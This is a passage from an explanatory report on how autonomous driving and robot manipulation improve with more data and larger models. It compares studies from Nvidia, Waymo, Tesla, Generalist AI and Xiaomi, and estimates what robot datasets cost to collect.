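In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues studied an end-to-end system at the chip company Nvidia, in which one network plans a path directly from camera images. They trained it on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries and tested it in areas absent from the training data. Their main measure was the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions three seconds ahead. When trained on all the data, the system had an average error of 0.91 metres.

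They estimated that reducing this error by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving. A 3% reduction would take 29,000 hours, and a 5% reduction 273,000. The requirement rises steeply because the fitted curve flattens towards a minimum only about 7% below the error they had already reached. These figures may be too low, since an earlier fit, based on datasets of up to 2,048 hours, predicted that about 4,800 hours would be enough for a result that took 8,192.

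The minimum is a limit of that model, though. A larger model, with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours of data. A developer who sees little improvement from extra data may need a larger model.

The averages also conceal differences between manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Error with 4,096 hours | Error with 8,192 hours |
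| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping in lane | 91.8% | 0.903 m | 0.880 m |
| Changing lanes | 3.0% | 1.583 m | 1.543 m |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.793 m | 1.731 m |

Across the whole range of dataset sizes, lane keeping improved most and lane changing improved more slowly. Turning improved steadily but began to level off with the largest datasets. In a separate test with 512 hours of data, adding two side cameras cut the error in turns and lane changes by 4–5% but left lane keeping almost unchanged. Because more than nine-tenths of the data was lane keeping, the overall average barely changed and hid the benefit of the extra cameras.

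In closed-loop simulation, the models tested by Naumann and colleagues stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, although their open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. The simulation used two highway scenarios with little traffic and measured the average distance driven before the car left the drivable area, which levelled off near one kilometre. Enlarging the planning part of the network did not help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's. The researchers partly attributed the plateau to accumulating errors, since recordings of good human drivers contain few recoveries from the edge of a lane.

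This conflicts with Waymo's result. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found a mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop scores because they compared models of different designs. That cannot explain Nvidia's plateau, which appeared when the design stayed fixed and only the data grew. Other differences seem more likely to matter, though neither study isolates their effects. Nvidia's models had to interpret simulated images and received no history of the scene, while Waymo's received exact positions and five seconds of history. Waymo also had about 55 times as many hours of data.

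A later Nvidia model also showed diminishing returns from more training data. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that a version with 500 million parameters had a prediction error of 1.016 metres after training on 100,000 video segments, 0.880 metres with 500,000 and 0.874 metres with 2 million. However, every version trained for the same number of steps, so the one with the most data may have needed longer training to benefit from it.

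### Why rare events stay hard

A model's average error can keep falling while its handling of dangerous situations hardly changes. Suppose an object falls from a truck in front of the car once every 100,000 miles, and the danger lasts for a tenth of a mile, or one-millionth of all driving. Even if the model's error is 100 times higher than usual during those moments, they contribute only about 0.01% of its average error. Fixing the problem completely would therefore lower the average far less than making lane keeping slightly smoother.

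Collecting more ordinary driving is a slow way to learn about such events. The 5.6 million miles in Waymo's study would contain about 56 of these falling objects. To get 560, a developer recording at random would need 56 million miles. The examples would also vary, from a ladder at night to a mattress in the rain. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would probably be missing from the original 5.6 million.

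Test sets drawn at random also contain too few dangerous moments to measure how well the model handles them. Proving that serious crashes are rare takes an enormous number of road miles.

### Selecting and simulating rare cases

Developers can get more from their recordings by choosing which ones to train on. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

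In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided driving data into groups and fitted a separate scaling law to each, to estimate how much adding data of that kind would improve various measures of driving. They then repeatedly added data from whichever group had the largest estimated improvement. The method beat other ways of choosing data while using up to 80% less of it. The comparison used a score for compliance with driving rules, so it doesn't show how much the method would reduce crashes.

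Developers also create dangerous situations in simulation, because selecting from recorded driving cannot supply an event that no car has recorded. A simulator can make a car cut across three lanes thousands of times without putting anyone at risk. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that these simulations must be closed-loop, with traffic that reacts to the self-driving car. Waymo says it has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation.

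Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the company combines simulation with road data. A model called the Critic searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo's software then generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them and tests the new version in simulation before it goes into the cars. Waymo also trains the driving model by reinforcement learning in the simulator. For scenes too unusual for road data or simulation to cover, such as a vehicle on fire, Waymo uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, that adds general knowledge from outside driving.

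These methods address the weaknesses of imitation fairly directly, including the shortage of recovery examples that may have held back Nvidia's models. But neither of Waymo's accounts reports how much simulation, the Critic or the vision-language model reduced failures, so it is hard to say how many road miles they can replace.

### What Tesla and Waymo show about data volume

Tesla and Waymo have taken different approaches to data. Tesla can collect it from customers' cars, which drive themselves under the owner's supervision using software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The software had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Tencent report on Tesla's results. If each subscriber used it for only 3,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover about 5 billion miles annually and would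 take about nine hours to match the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's scaling study.

Waymo has a smaller fleet, but each car has more equipment, including cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The cars also use detailed maps prepared in advance. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

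Tesla argues that cameras and good software are enough. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, told investors in July that experts had been wrong to insist on lidar, radar and detailed maps. "You can have safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras," he said, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. He also expected the time needed to launch in a new city to shrink towards zero, which would be a major advantage.

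Waymo replies that different kinds of sensor compensate for one another's weaknesses, such as cameras' poor visibility in heavy rain, and calls improving a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a "false summit". It argues that a human supervisor handles situations that a driverless car would have to resolve itself, so supervised miles leave out some of the most useful experience. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, warned against relying on a single end-to-end model, noting in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still make things up. Waymo therefore has a separate system check each planned path before the car follows it.

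Tesla's driverless service has grown quickly since it began in Austin in June 2025. The cars had safety monitors at first, but Tesla later removed them. Fort Worth became the seventh city with unmonitored rides on November 2, 2026, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. The others are Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. In September, Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026).

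Tesla's robotaxi service had covered 380,000 driverless miles by the company's July earnings call and nearly 2 million by the end of September. On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the total may include supervised driving. Waymo is still well ahead, with a spring average of 3.9 million miles a week, according to Lambert, compared with 558,000 driverless miles in Tesla's best week up to mid-October.

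The safety records are harder to compare. Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, based on its own analysis of more than 220 million miles. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The robotaxis must have driven most of those 800,000 miles with a safety monitor on board, since Tesla had logged only 380,000 miles without one by July. Elluswamy said that there had been no "notable" incidents in those 380,000 miles, but they are too few for an estimate of serious crashes like Waymo's.

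The comparison does show that the company with the most recorded driving need not be the first to remove the driver. Waymo carried passengers without a driver years before Tesla did, although it had far fewer miles to learn from. This is less surprising given the scaling studies, because at DriveGPT's exponent even a thousand times as much data from ordinary driving would only about halve the loss. Tesla's service shows that a company can start driverless rides without lidar, but it has not yet shown that a company can match Waymo's safety without it.

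Tesla's fleet could still be very valuable as a source of rare events. Something that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about 500 times in 5 billion miles, and an owner who grabs the wheel may flag a moment worth studying. How much Tesla gains depends on how many of these moments its cars record and send back, and on how well the company selects them for training.

Comparing Waymo and Tesla can't show how much an extra mile of driving improves a self-driving system, because the companies also differ in their sensors, maps, software, cities, willingness to accept risk and starting dates. Waymo grew out of a Google project that began in 2009. According to Kothari, it took ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla's robotaxis reached the same number in about 18 months. But Tesla's count leaves out years of supervised driving by customers, and Tesla launched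 its robotaxis when better chips and training methods were available.

Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars would be a stronger test of Tesla's approach than a robotaxi service, because owners drive in many more places. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla has promised it for 2027.

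## Do robots that handle objects improve with scale?

Robots that handle objects improve with more data and larger models. Since late 2025, several developers have shown this on real machines as well as in prediction error. But the rate of improvement differs so much between tasks that nobody can yet forecast a robot's success rate the way Hoffmann and colleagues' formula forecasts a language model's loss. Tasks that require precision seem especially hard to master by collecting more demonstrations.

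### Variety before volume

Few roboticists had measured scaling before 2025. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers on robot foundation models and on language models that help to run robots, and found that only 13% tested the effect of scale. For each test with at least three data points, they fitted a power law to the robot's success rate. This gave 147 curves for data, 43 for model size and 24 for compute, though all the compute curves came from a single paper. They concluded that robots improve with more of each resource, and do so faster than language models.

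This evidence is only suggestive. A power law with a constant has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit almost any three points exactly, leaving no points to test it. The exponents that Sartor and Thompson cite for language describe prediction loss, whereas their own curves describe completed tasks. Researchers also have more reason to publish a scaling test that worked than one that didn't.

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained policies for single tasks on demonstrations that people had recorded with handheld grippers, then tested the policies on real robots in new places with new objects. According to *Physical AI*, performance roughly followed a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. More demonstrations in the same places stopped helping beyond a certain point.

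The exponents ranged from 0.446 to 0.844, according to Sartor and Thompson. With exponents in this range, halving the gap between a policy's score and a perfect score takes between 2.3 and 4.7 times as many places or objects. Lin and colleagues used their findings to plan data collection for two tasks. In one afternoon, four people gathered enough data to train policies that succeeded about 90% of the time in unfamiliar places.

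Variety in the training data helps because it removes shortcuts. A policy trained in one kitchen can learn to find the cup by its position relative to a blue tile, which can fail in another kitchen. With thirty kitchens in the training data, the policy has to recognise the cup. *Physical AI* cites another study, using computer-generated datasets, in which varying the positions of the camera and the objects helped most. In a study of walking robots, adding data from new robot bodies helped more than adding more data from the same ones.

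However, Lin and colleagues trained each policy for only one task. Their exponents show how much data a robot needs to learn to do a known task in a new place, but not how much it needs to learn many different tasks.

### From 270,000 hours to a million

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a company post from November 2025, describes models trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation. The company compared models with about 1 billion, 6 billion and 7 billion parameters on a long task excluded from training. The smallest model stopped improving early, while the larger ones kept improving as training continued. The largest version of the driving model DriveGPT was instead limited by too little data. The two results suggest that models for robots and vehicles, like language models, need data and model size to grow together.

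Generalist AI also pretrained models on different amounts of data, trained them further on 16 sets of tasks and measured how well they predicted the next movement. It fitted this formula:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the prediction error after the further training, D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. The post gives no value for α, so outsiders can't work out how much data a given improvement would take. The formula also includes no minimum error, which implies that enough data would remove the error completely. Waymo's driving results fitted a curve with a minimum above zero much better than one without.

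In blind tests on real robots, more pretraining data raised the average success rate. Some of the models had only 5.6 hours of data for the task itself. The best success rates, up to 99%, came from models trained on the full pretraining dataset and more than 550 hours of task data.

In April 2026 Generalist AI followed with GEN-1, trained on about half a million hours of data. The company reported success rates for three tasks, each learned from about one hour of robot data.

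| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is the better evidence for scale, because it compares the same design with and without pretraining. Besides having more data than GEN-0, GEN-1 used more compute, learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, and had new techniques for choosing movements while running. The average failure rate fell from 36% to 1%, although the dataset less than doubled. If data alone had caused this, the exponent would have to be about 5.8, seven times the steepest that Lin and colleagues found. Most of the improvement almost certainly came from the other changes.

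GEN-1 also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help, and folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0. Generalist AI acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% success on some tasks, and that some jobs need a rate above 99% to be useful.

*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes Generalist AI's newest model, from August 2026, which can copy a short, simple task after seeing one example, with no further training. Its average success rate across ten tasks was 59%, according to IoT Tech News. That is far below 99%, but a robot that needs one example instead of an hour of recordings would be much cheaper to move between jobs.

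Dyna Robotics (2026) has tested the widest range of dataset sizes so far, pretraining its DYNA-2 model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of first-person video of people. When it announced the model in August, the company said that robot performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with more hours of human data. After further training on robot data, the four versions scored 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% overall on a set of 14 tasks, according to the newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*.

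Performance on individual tasks was much less predictable than the average. The first three versions of the robot, trained on up to 100,000 hours of video, never turned the key in a lockbox, but the version trained on a million hours succeeded 90% of the time. Anyone forecasting from the first three would have expected it to keep failing. A smooth average can hide such jumps, which matters because a customer usually cares about one particular task.

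### Does better prediction mean more finished tasks?

In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a team at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi measured both prediction error and success on real robots. Its full dataset has more than 100,000 hours of manipulation, recorded by people with handheld grippers. For the scaling tests, the team took about 20,000 of these hours and pretrained copies of a 5-billion-parameter vision-language-action model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of them. The error on held-out recordings kept falling with the two larger datasets, but with the two smaller ones it fell and then rose, a sign that the model had started to memorise its examples.

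The team then gave each copy the same further training on robot data and tested it on four household tasks, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa. The training data included these tasks, but not the rooms or the particular objects used in the tests.

| Hours of manipulation in pretraining | Success on real robots | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 31% |
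| 20,000 | 75% | 25% |

The gains in pretraining carried over to real tasks. Shoe storage improved most, from complete failure without pretraining on manipulation to 75% with all 20,000 hours.

These figures allow a rough estimate of an exponent for completed tasks, which few studies provide. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, failures fell approximately as D^(−0.3), so halving them takes about ten times as much data. On that curve, 100,000 hours would reduce failures to about 15%, and reaching 1% would take around 800 million hours. The last figure is too uncertain to be a forecast, since it extends a curve through three points by a factor of 40,000. Still, it suggests that developers who want 99% success will need better methods as well as more hours, which fits what Generalist AI did with GEN-1.

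Larger models helped too. Versions with about 2.6 billion, 5.1 billion and 10.5 billion parameters succeeded 61%, 75% and 79% of the time. The three sizes differed less in prediction error than the models trained on different amounts of data, and Xiaomi's team concluded that data was the main bottleneck. Yet on the real robots, the largest model's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than the smallest's, although it was slightly worse than the middle one at tidying a sofa.

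New combinations of skills remain difficult, though progress is fast. RoboCasa365 is a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Among tasks it had trained on, Xiaomi's model succeeded at 80% of those that required a single skill and 57% of those with multiple steps. It succeeded at 32% of multi-step tasks that were new to it, compared with 8% for the previous best model.

### Scaling a world model

The models described so far choose movements directly, whereas a world model lets a planning program search for good ones. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models improve with scale. They trained versions with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot, with about 6,700 hours of recorded actions.

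RoboJEPA's world model predicts how a numerical description of the scene, rather than the image itself, will change when the robot acts. A separate network, which stays fixed, produces this description from each camera image. To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the finished result. The planner tries many sequences of movements in the world model and looks for the one whose predicted outcome is closest to that picture. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new image and plans again. Computing a plan of several steps with the largest model takes a few seconds.

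Prediction error followed this curve:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is training compute, E is the minimum error, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The exponent changes as compute grows, whereas in an ordinary power law it is fixed. Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, then used it to predict the error of the two larger models. Its predictions were off by about a third as much as those of an ordinary power law. This is a stronger test than most robot studies offer, because the larger models' results were not used to fit the curve.

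The curve also shows that the models are running out of data. For recordings from a real robot arm, the published constants give a minimum error of 0.218, and the largest training run ends only 2–3% above it. Zholus and colleagues had already trained on the same recordings several times, and they expect further progress to require more varied data.

Models with lower error planned better on simple simulated tasks, such as moving the gripper to a given position. But error was a poor predictor of success when the arm had to reach around a large object. On that task, success rose only weakly with compute, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with 1 billion. This was because the models had been trained to build on their own predictions for only two steps, and getting around an obstacle takes a longer plan. When Zholus and colleagues extended this to ten steps in the last phase of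 training and added sharper images, results improved clearly with compute.

The change in training also lowered the minimum error, so the minimum depends partly on the training method. Some abilities still appeared only at a certain scale. For example, no version could push an object towards a target until training compute reached about 10^22 FLOP.

On a real arm, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped objects 67% of the time, lifted them 50% of the time and completed a pick-and-place task 27% of the time. The 4-billion-parameter model's rates were 60%, 30% and 21%. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, which took written instructions instead of a picture. It did better on pick-and-place, at 53%, but when told only to grasp or lift an object, it succeeded 5% and 0% of the time. They suspect that words such as "lift" were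 rare in its training data, which would explain why it failed at parts of a task it could do as a whole.

### The price of precision

Lin and colleagues tested whether a policy works in a new place. In factory assembly, a robot often does the same job in the same place but has to fit a part precisely. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured in simulation how many demonstrations a policy needs as the permitted error shrinks. In their main test, a robot arm puts a square peg into a square hole. They varied the gap between the peg and the hole from 10 millimetres down to 4, and trained more than 100 policies across this and two other tasks.

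For a fixed success rate, they found that

log₂ N = m / (P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations and P is the clearance. The constant c is the limit of the whole system, a clearance that it could not reach with any amount of data, and m and n are fitted constants. (Base 2 is the base that makes the paper's published constants agree with one another.)

For 70% success at inserting the peg, m is 14.95, n is 7.55 and c is 2.35 millimetres. At a clearance P of 10 millimetres, the exponent m/(P − c) + n is 14.95/7.65 + 7.55 = 9.50, so N is 2^9.50, or about 730 demonstrations. At 5 millimetres, the exponent is 13.19 and N is about 9,400, which is 13 times as many. Reducing the clearance to 4 millimetres multiplies that number by almost 11.

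| Clearance | Demonstrations for 70% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 mm | about 730 | about 2,300 |
| 7 mm | about 1,700 | about 12,000 |
| 5 mm | about 9,400 | about 300,000 |
| 4 mm | about 100,000 | about 29 million |

Each halving of the clearance multiplies the data required by a larger factor than the halving before it, and the requirement grows without limit as the clearance approaches c. Under an ordinary power law, the factor would stay the same.

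The value of c depends on the robot's cameras and on how much the set-up varies. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres, which would make a clearance of 4 millimetres almost impossible to achieve. Fixing the objects' sizes and angles, while still varying their positions, lowered c to 1.00 millimetres.

The most surprising improvement came from collecting demonstrations with a less reliable program. Xu and colleagues first used a cautious program that made two extra alignment movements at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres. They replaced it with a program that went straight in and succeeded only about half the time, and kept only the successful attempts. With these demonstrations, c fell to 1.27 millimetres. The cautious program's corrections had paired similar images with different movements, so the policy had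 no consistent movement to copy.

The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. Xu and colleagues used datasets of sizes such as 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 demonstrations, so the largest figures in the table are extrapolated far beyond their data. They did only one training run for each combination of clearance and dataset size. They also chose c to best fit just a few clearances, so a close fit is weaker evidence for the law than it seems. They did not test the law on a physical robot or with reinforcement learning, which lets a policy practise the difficult last millimetres. But the finding that a wrist camera can help more than a huge increase in data is plausible, since no number of demonstrations can teach a robot to react to something it can't see.

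### How far to trust the curves

Many robot scaling laws predict the error in copying recorded movements, but a lower error does not guarantee that the robot will complete more tasks. *Physical AI* cites the 2022 robomimic study, in which researchers saved copies of a policy at different stages of training. The copy with the lowest error on held-out recordings succeeded significantly less often than the copy with the highest success rate.

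In theory, two policies with the same prediction error can differ greatly in how often they finish a task, depending on how well they recover from mistakes. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations like those in the demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that its expected number of mistakes over a task of T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. In this worst case, one early mistake leads to more until the end of the task, and a task twice as long needs an error rate a quarter as high to keep the expected number of mistakes the same. If an expert also shows the policy what to do in the situations it reaches, that number can grow in proportion to T instead.

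Generalist AI found a related problem when it compared training datasets from different suppliers. A model trained on two datasets combined had a prediction error about 3% higher than models trained on either one alone, but it did better on a measure of whether its proposed movements stay close to the recorded ones. The company suggests that a model with this profile may be a better starting point for reinforcement learning, so choosing the model with the lowest prediction error could mean rejecting the more useful one.

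Still, four sets of experiments link scale to success on real robots. Xiaomi's and Generalist AI's success rates rose with pretraining data, and RoboJEPA's tended to rise with model size. In the fourth set, the Toyota Research Institute tested broadly pretrained policies in blind trials. *Physical AI* reports that adapting a pretrained policy to a new task took between a fifth and a third as much task data as training one for that task alone. Without this adaptation, the pretrained policy gave mixed results.

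The experiments and the critics are probably both right. When developers keep the training method fixed and average over several tasks, models with lower prediction error usually succeed more often. Prediction error is much less reliable for choosing between training methods or forecasting success on a single task, as RoboJEPA's obstacle test and Dyna's lockbox show.

Robot recordings are so alike that counting hours also overstates how much a policy can learn from them. *Physical AI* describes a method called CUPID that estimates how each demonstration affects a policy's results. Its developers matched the best existing results on a simulated benchmark using less than a third of the demonstrations. If two-thirds of a dataset adds nothing, a curve that plots performance against the total number of recordings partly measures how carefully people collected them.

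Exponents from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason, and because the tasks and measures differ.

| Source | What increased | What fell | Exponent | Increase needed to halve it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Text | Loss | 0.095 | about 1,500 times |
| Huang and colleagues | Driving examples | Loss | 0.102 | about 900 times |
| Lin and colleagues | Places or objects | Gap to a perfect score | 0.446 to 0.844 | 2.3 to 4.7 times |
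| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, estimated from its success rates | Hours of pretraining | Failures | about 0.3 | about 10 times |
| Xu and colleagues, peg with 10 mm clearance | Demonstrations | Failures | 0.72 | 2.6 times |
| Xu and colleagues, peg with 4 mm clearance | Demonstrations | Failures | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Xu and colleagues, stacking blocks 8 mm wide | Demonstrations | Failures | 0.06 | about 100,000 times |

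The last three rows come from the same simulated robot arm and learning method, yet halving failures requires anywhere from less than three times as much data to about 100,000 times as much. Manipulation probably has no single exponent, so a developer would have to measure one for each kind of task, and perhaps for each tolerance.

Measuring improvement on real robots is slow because every trial takes time and someone has to reset the scene. When Xiaomi's team taught its model four new tasks from a total of 36 hours of recordings, the model succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5. Each model had only 40 trials, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 60% to 86% for Xiaomi's model and about 26% to 55% for π0.5. These ranges don't overlap, so the advantage is real. Detecting a smaller difference, such as the rise from 69% to 75% when Xiaomi last doubled its data, would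 take more than 400 trials of each model.

*Physical AI* concludes that the evidence supports steady gains from more varied data and broad pretraining, but not universal scaling exponents, a best model size for a given amount of compute, or a dependable link between loss and success. It recommends experiments that vary the amount and variety of data separately, keep the training method and test conditions fixed, and hold back one large training run to check the forecast. RoboJEPA held back such a run to check its forecast of prediction error. A similar test for task completion would be more useful to anyone planning to buy robots, especially if it also compared different sensors, since a policy that has stopped improving may benefit more from an extra camera than from more recordings.

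## How scarce is robot training data, and what could replace it?

Recordings from real robots are scarce, and the public ones total only about 20,000 hours. Developers have therefore turned to recordings that people make without a robot, and by late 2026 several companies had about a million hours of them. These recordings help robots cope with unfamiliar objects and places, but most successful methods still finish training with some data from the robot itself.

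### The largest datasets

*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists the hours in the main public datasets. DROID, which 50 people took a year to record, has 350 hours. Open X-Embodiment pools 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot but has only 2,000 to 3,000 hours. Private collections are far larger, especially those recorded without a robot.

| Dataset or owner | Hours | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
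| DROID | 350 | Teleoperated robots |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2,000–3,000 | 22 kinds of robot |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | A fleet of 100 teleoperated robots |
| Physical Intelligence, for its model π0 | over 10,000 | 7 kinds of robot |
| Xiaomi | over 100,000 | People using handheld grippers |
| Generalist AI | about 500,000 | Manipulation in homes, warehouses and workplaces |
| Maniformer | over 1 million | Recordings made without robots |
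| Nvidia's Human-1M | 1 million | First-person video with head and hand tracking |
| Dyna Robotics | over 1 million | First-person video |

The figure from Maniformer, a subsidiary of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, comes from Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*. Nvidia released 100,000 hours of Human-1M in November 2026 and kept the other 900,000 private, according to O’Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026).

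Outsiders can't check most of these totals. 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, cites an estimate that the world has only about 500,000 hours of high-quality data on physical interaction. Generalist AI says it alone has that much, so the estimate must use a stricter standard or leave out private data.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels. In his *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many robots had produced in parallel in under a year.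 At that rate, a robot dataset of the same size as the model's would take 100,000 years to collect.

The result is easy to reproduce for text alone. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour, at four tokens for every three words. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would take 750 million hours to read, or about 86,000 years without a break. The roughly 10,000 hours of robot data used to train π0 come to slightly more than one year.

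Since then, the largest datasets have grown about a hundredfold, to a million hours, or 114 years. That cuts the ratio from about 100,000 to about 900 if human recordings count, but the whole public supply of robot recordings is still just over two years' worth. The ratio also depends on which language model is used for comparison. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that GPT-3, which was already useful in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens. Reading those would take about 15 million hours, only 15 times the length of the largest collections of human recordings.

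### Why hours and tokens don't compare

All these ratios depend on how one converts tokens into hours. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026) reports that Yao Maoqing, who runs Maniformer, equates 100 trillion tokens with 10 billion hours of speech and concludes that robot data is more than 10,000 times too small. His conversion works out at 10,000 tokens an hour, half the reading rate above.

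Counting images instead makes robot data look far more plentiful than it is, because most video frames are almost identical to the one before. An hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames. If a model cuts each frame into 256 tokens, an hour holds about 28 million tokens and a million hours hold 28 trillion, close to the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to train its language model Qwen3. Text is less repetitive because writers have already left out most of what readers don't need, such as every second of a hand resting on a table.

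*具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports on an industry panel that included Peng Pai, a co-founder of the Chinese robotics company COWA. Peng said that a model may learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres of driving on an empty road, while one plastic bag at a busy market junction may reveal a conflict between lidar and camera readings. Peng also said that many targets of a million hours or more of data come from converting token counts, and that nobody can yet confirm or refute them.

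The size of a language dataset also doesn't show how much data a robot needs. A vision-language-action model, for instance, starts with knowledge from text and images. Yao estimates that robots need 100 million hours of data to reach 70–80% success on common tasks, but he gives no scaling curve to support this, and his company collects this kind of data.

### What a year of collection would produce

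A company that ran 1,000 robots for 8 hours a day, 250 days a year, would get 2 million robot-hours but far fewer hours of usable data.

*Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that teleoperation took two people and yielded about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, compared with about 45 minutes for one person filming their own hands. Some of the recordings are poor. In *SiMDex* (2026), a study of robot hands doing assembly work, researchers kept about half of their teleoperated recordings. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) selected 50,000 of 104,000 hours of human video, or 48%.

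The next table applies these figures to the 4 million person-hours that 1,000 teleoperated robots would need.

| | Teleoperation | First-person video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person-hours of work | 4 million | 4 million |
| Hours of demonstrations | about 930,000 | 3 million |
| Hours left after selection | about 470,000 | about 1.4 million |
| Person-hours per usable hour | 8.6 | 2.8 |

Wages differ widely between countries, but at an illustrative $10 an hour, labour for the teleoperated dataset would cost $40 million, or about $86 per usable hour. At $30 an hour, it would cost three times as much. The robots would add at least $20 million, since even ALOHA, a low-cost pair of arms, costs about $20,000 per station according to *HumanScale*.

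At these rates, Yao's 100 million hours would take about 860 million person-hours, or roughly 430,000 people working full-time for a year. The labour would cost $8.6 billion at $10 an hour, and matching Goldberg's 100,000 years would cost about $75 billion. These sums are huge for robotics, but not for an AI industry whose capital spending is near $1 trillion a year. The industry could therefore buy enough hours to close much of the gap, though millions of them might be very similar.

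The usable share of recordings could also rise. Most of the recordings that *SiMDex*'s researchers set aside came from early sessions, when the operators were still learning. *LDA-1B* (2026) reports a 10% gain from including low-quality recordings that developers usually discard. Its model can use them because it learns how actions change a scene as well as which actions to copy.

### Teleoperation and China's collection centres

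Teleoperation gives the most exact data, because each recording contains the commands that moved that particular robot. But operators often can't feel what the robot touches, as Potter points out, so teleoperation is a poor way to record delicate work.

Chinese companies run large centres for this purpose. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics has more than 150 robots in a building of nearly 6,000 square metres, with over 30 mock-ups of homes, shops, factories and medical settings, according to *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026). The centre has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside customers and wants to build a dataset of a million hours. At the yield in the table above, 150 robots would produce about 70,000 usable hours a year and need about 14 years to reach that goal. The centre also has more than 100 devices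 that record data without a robot, which should shorten that time.

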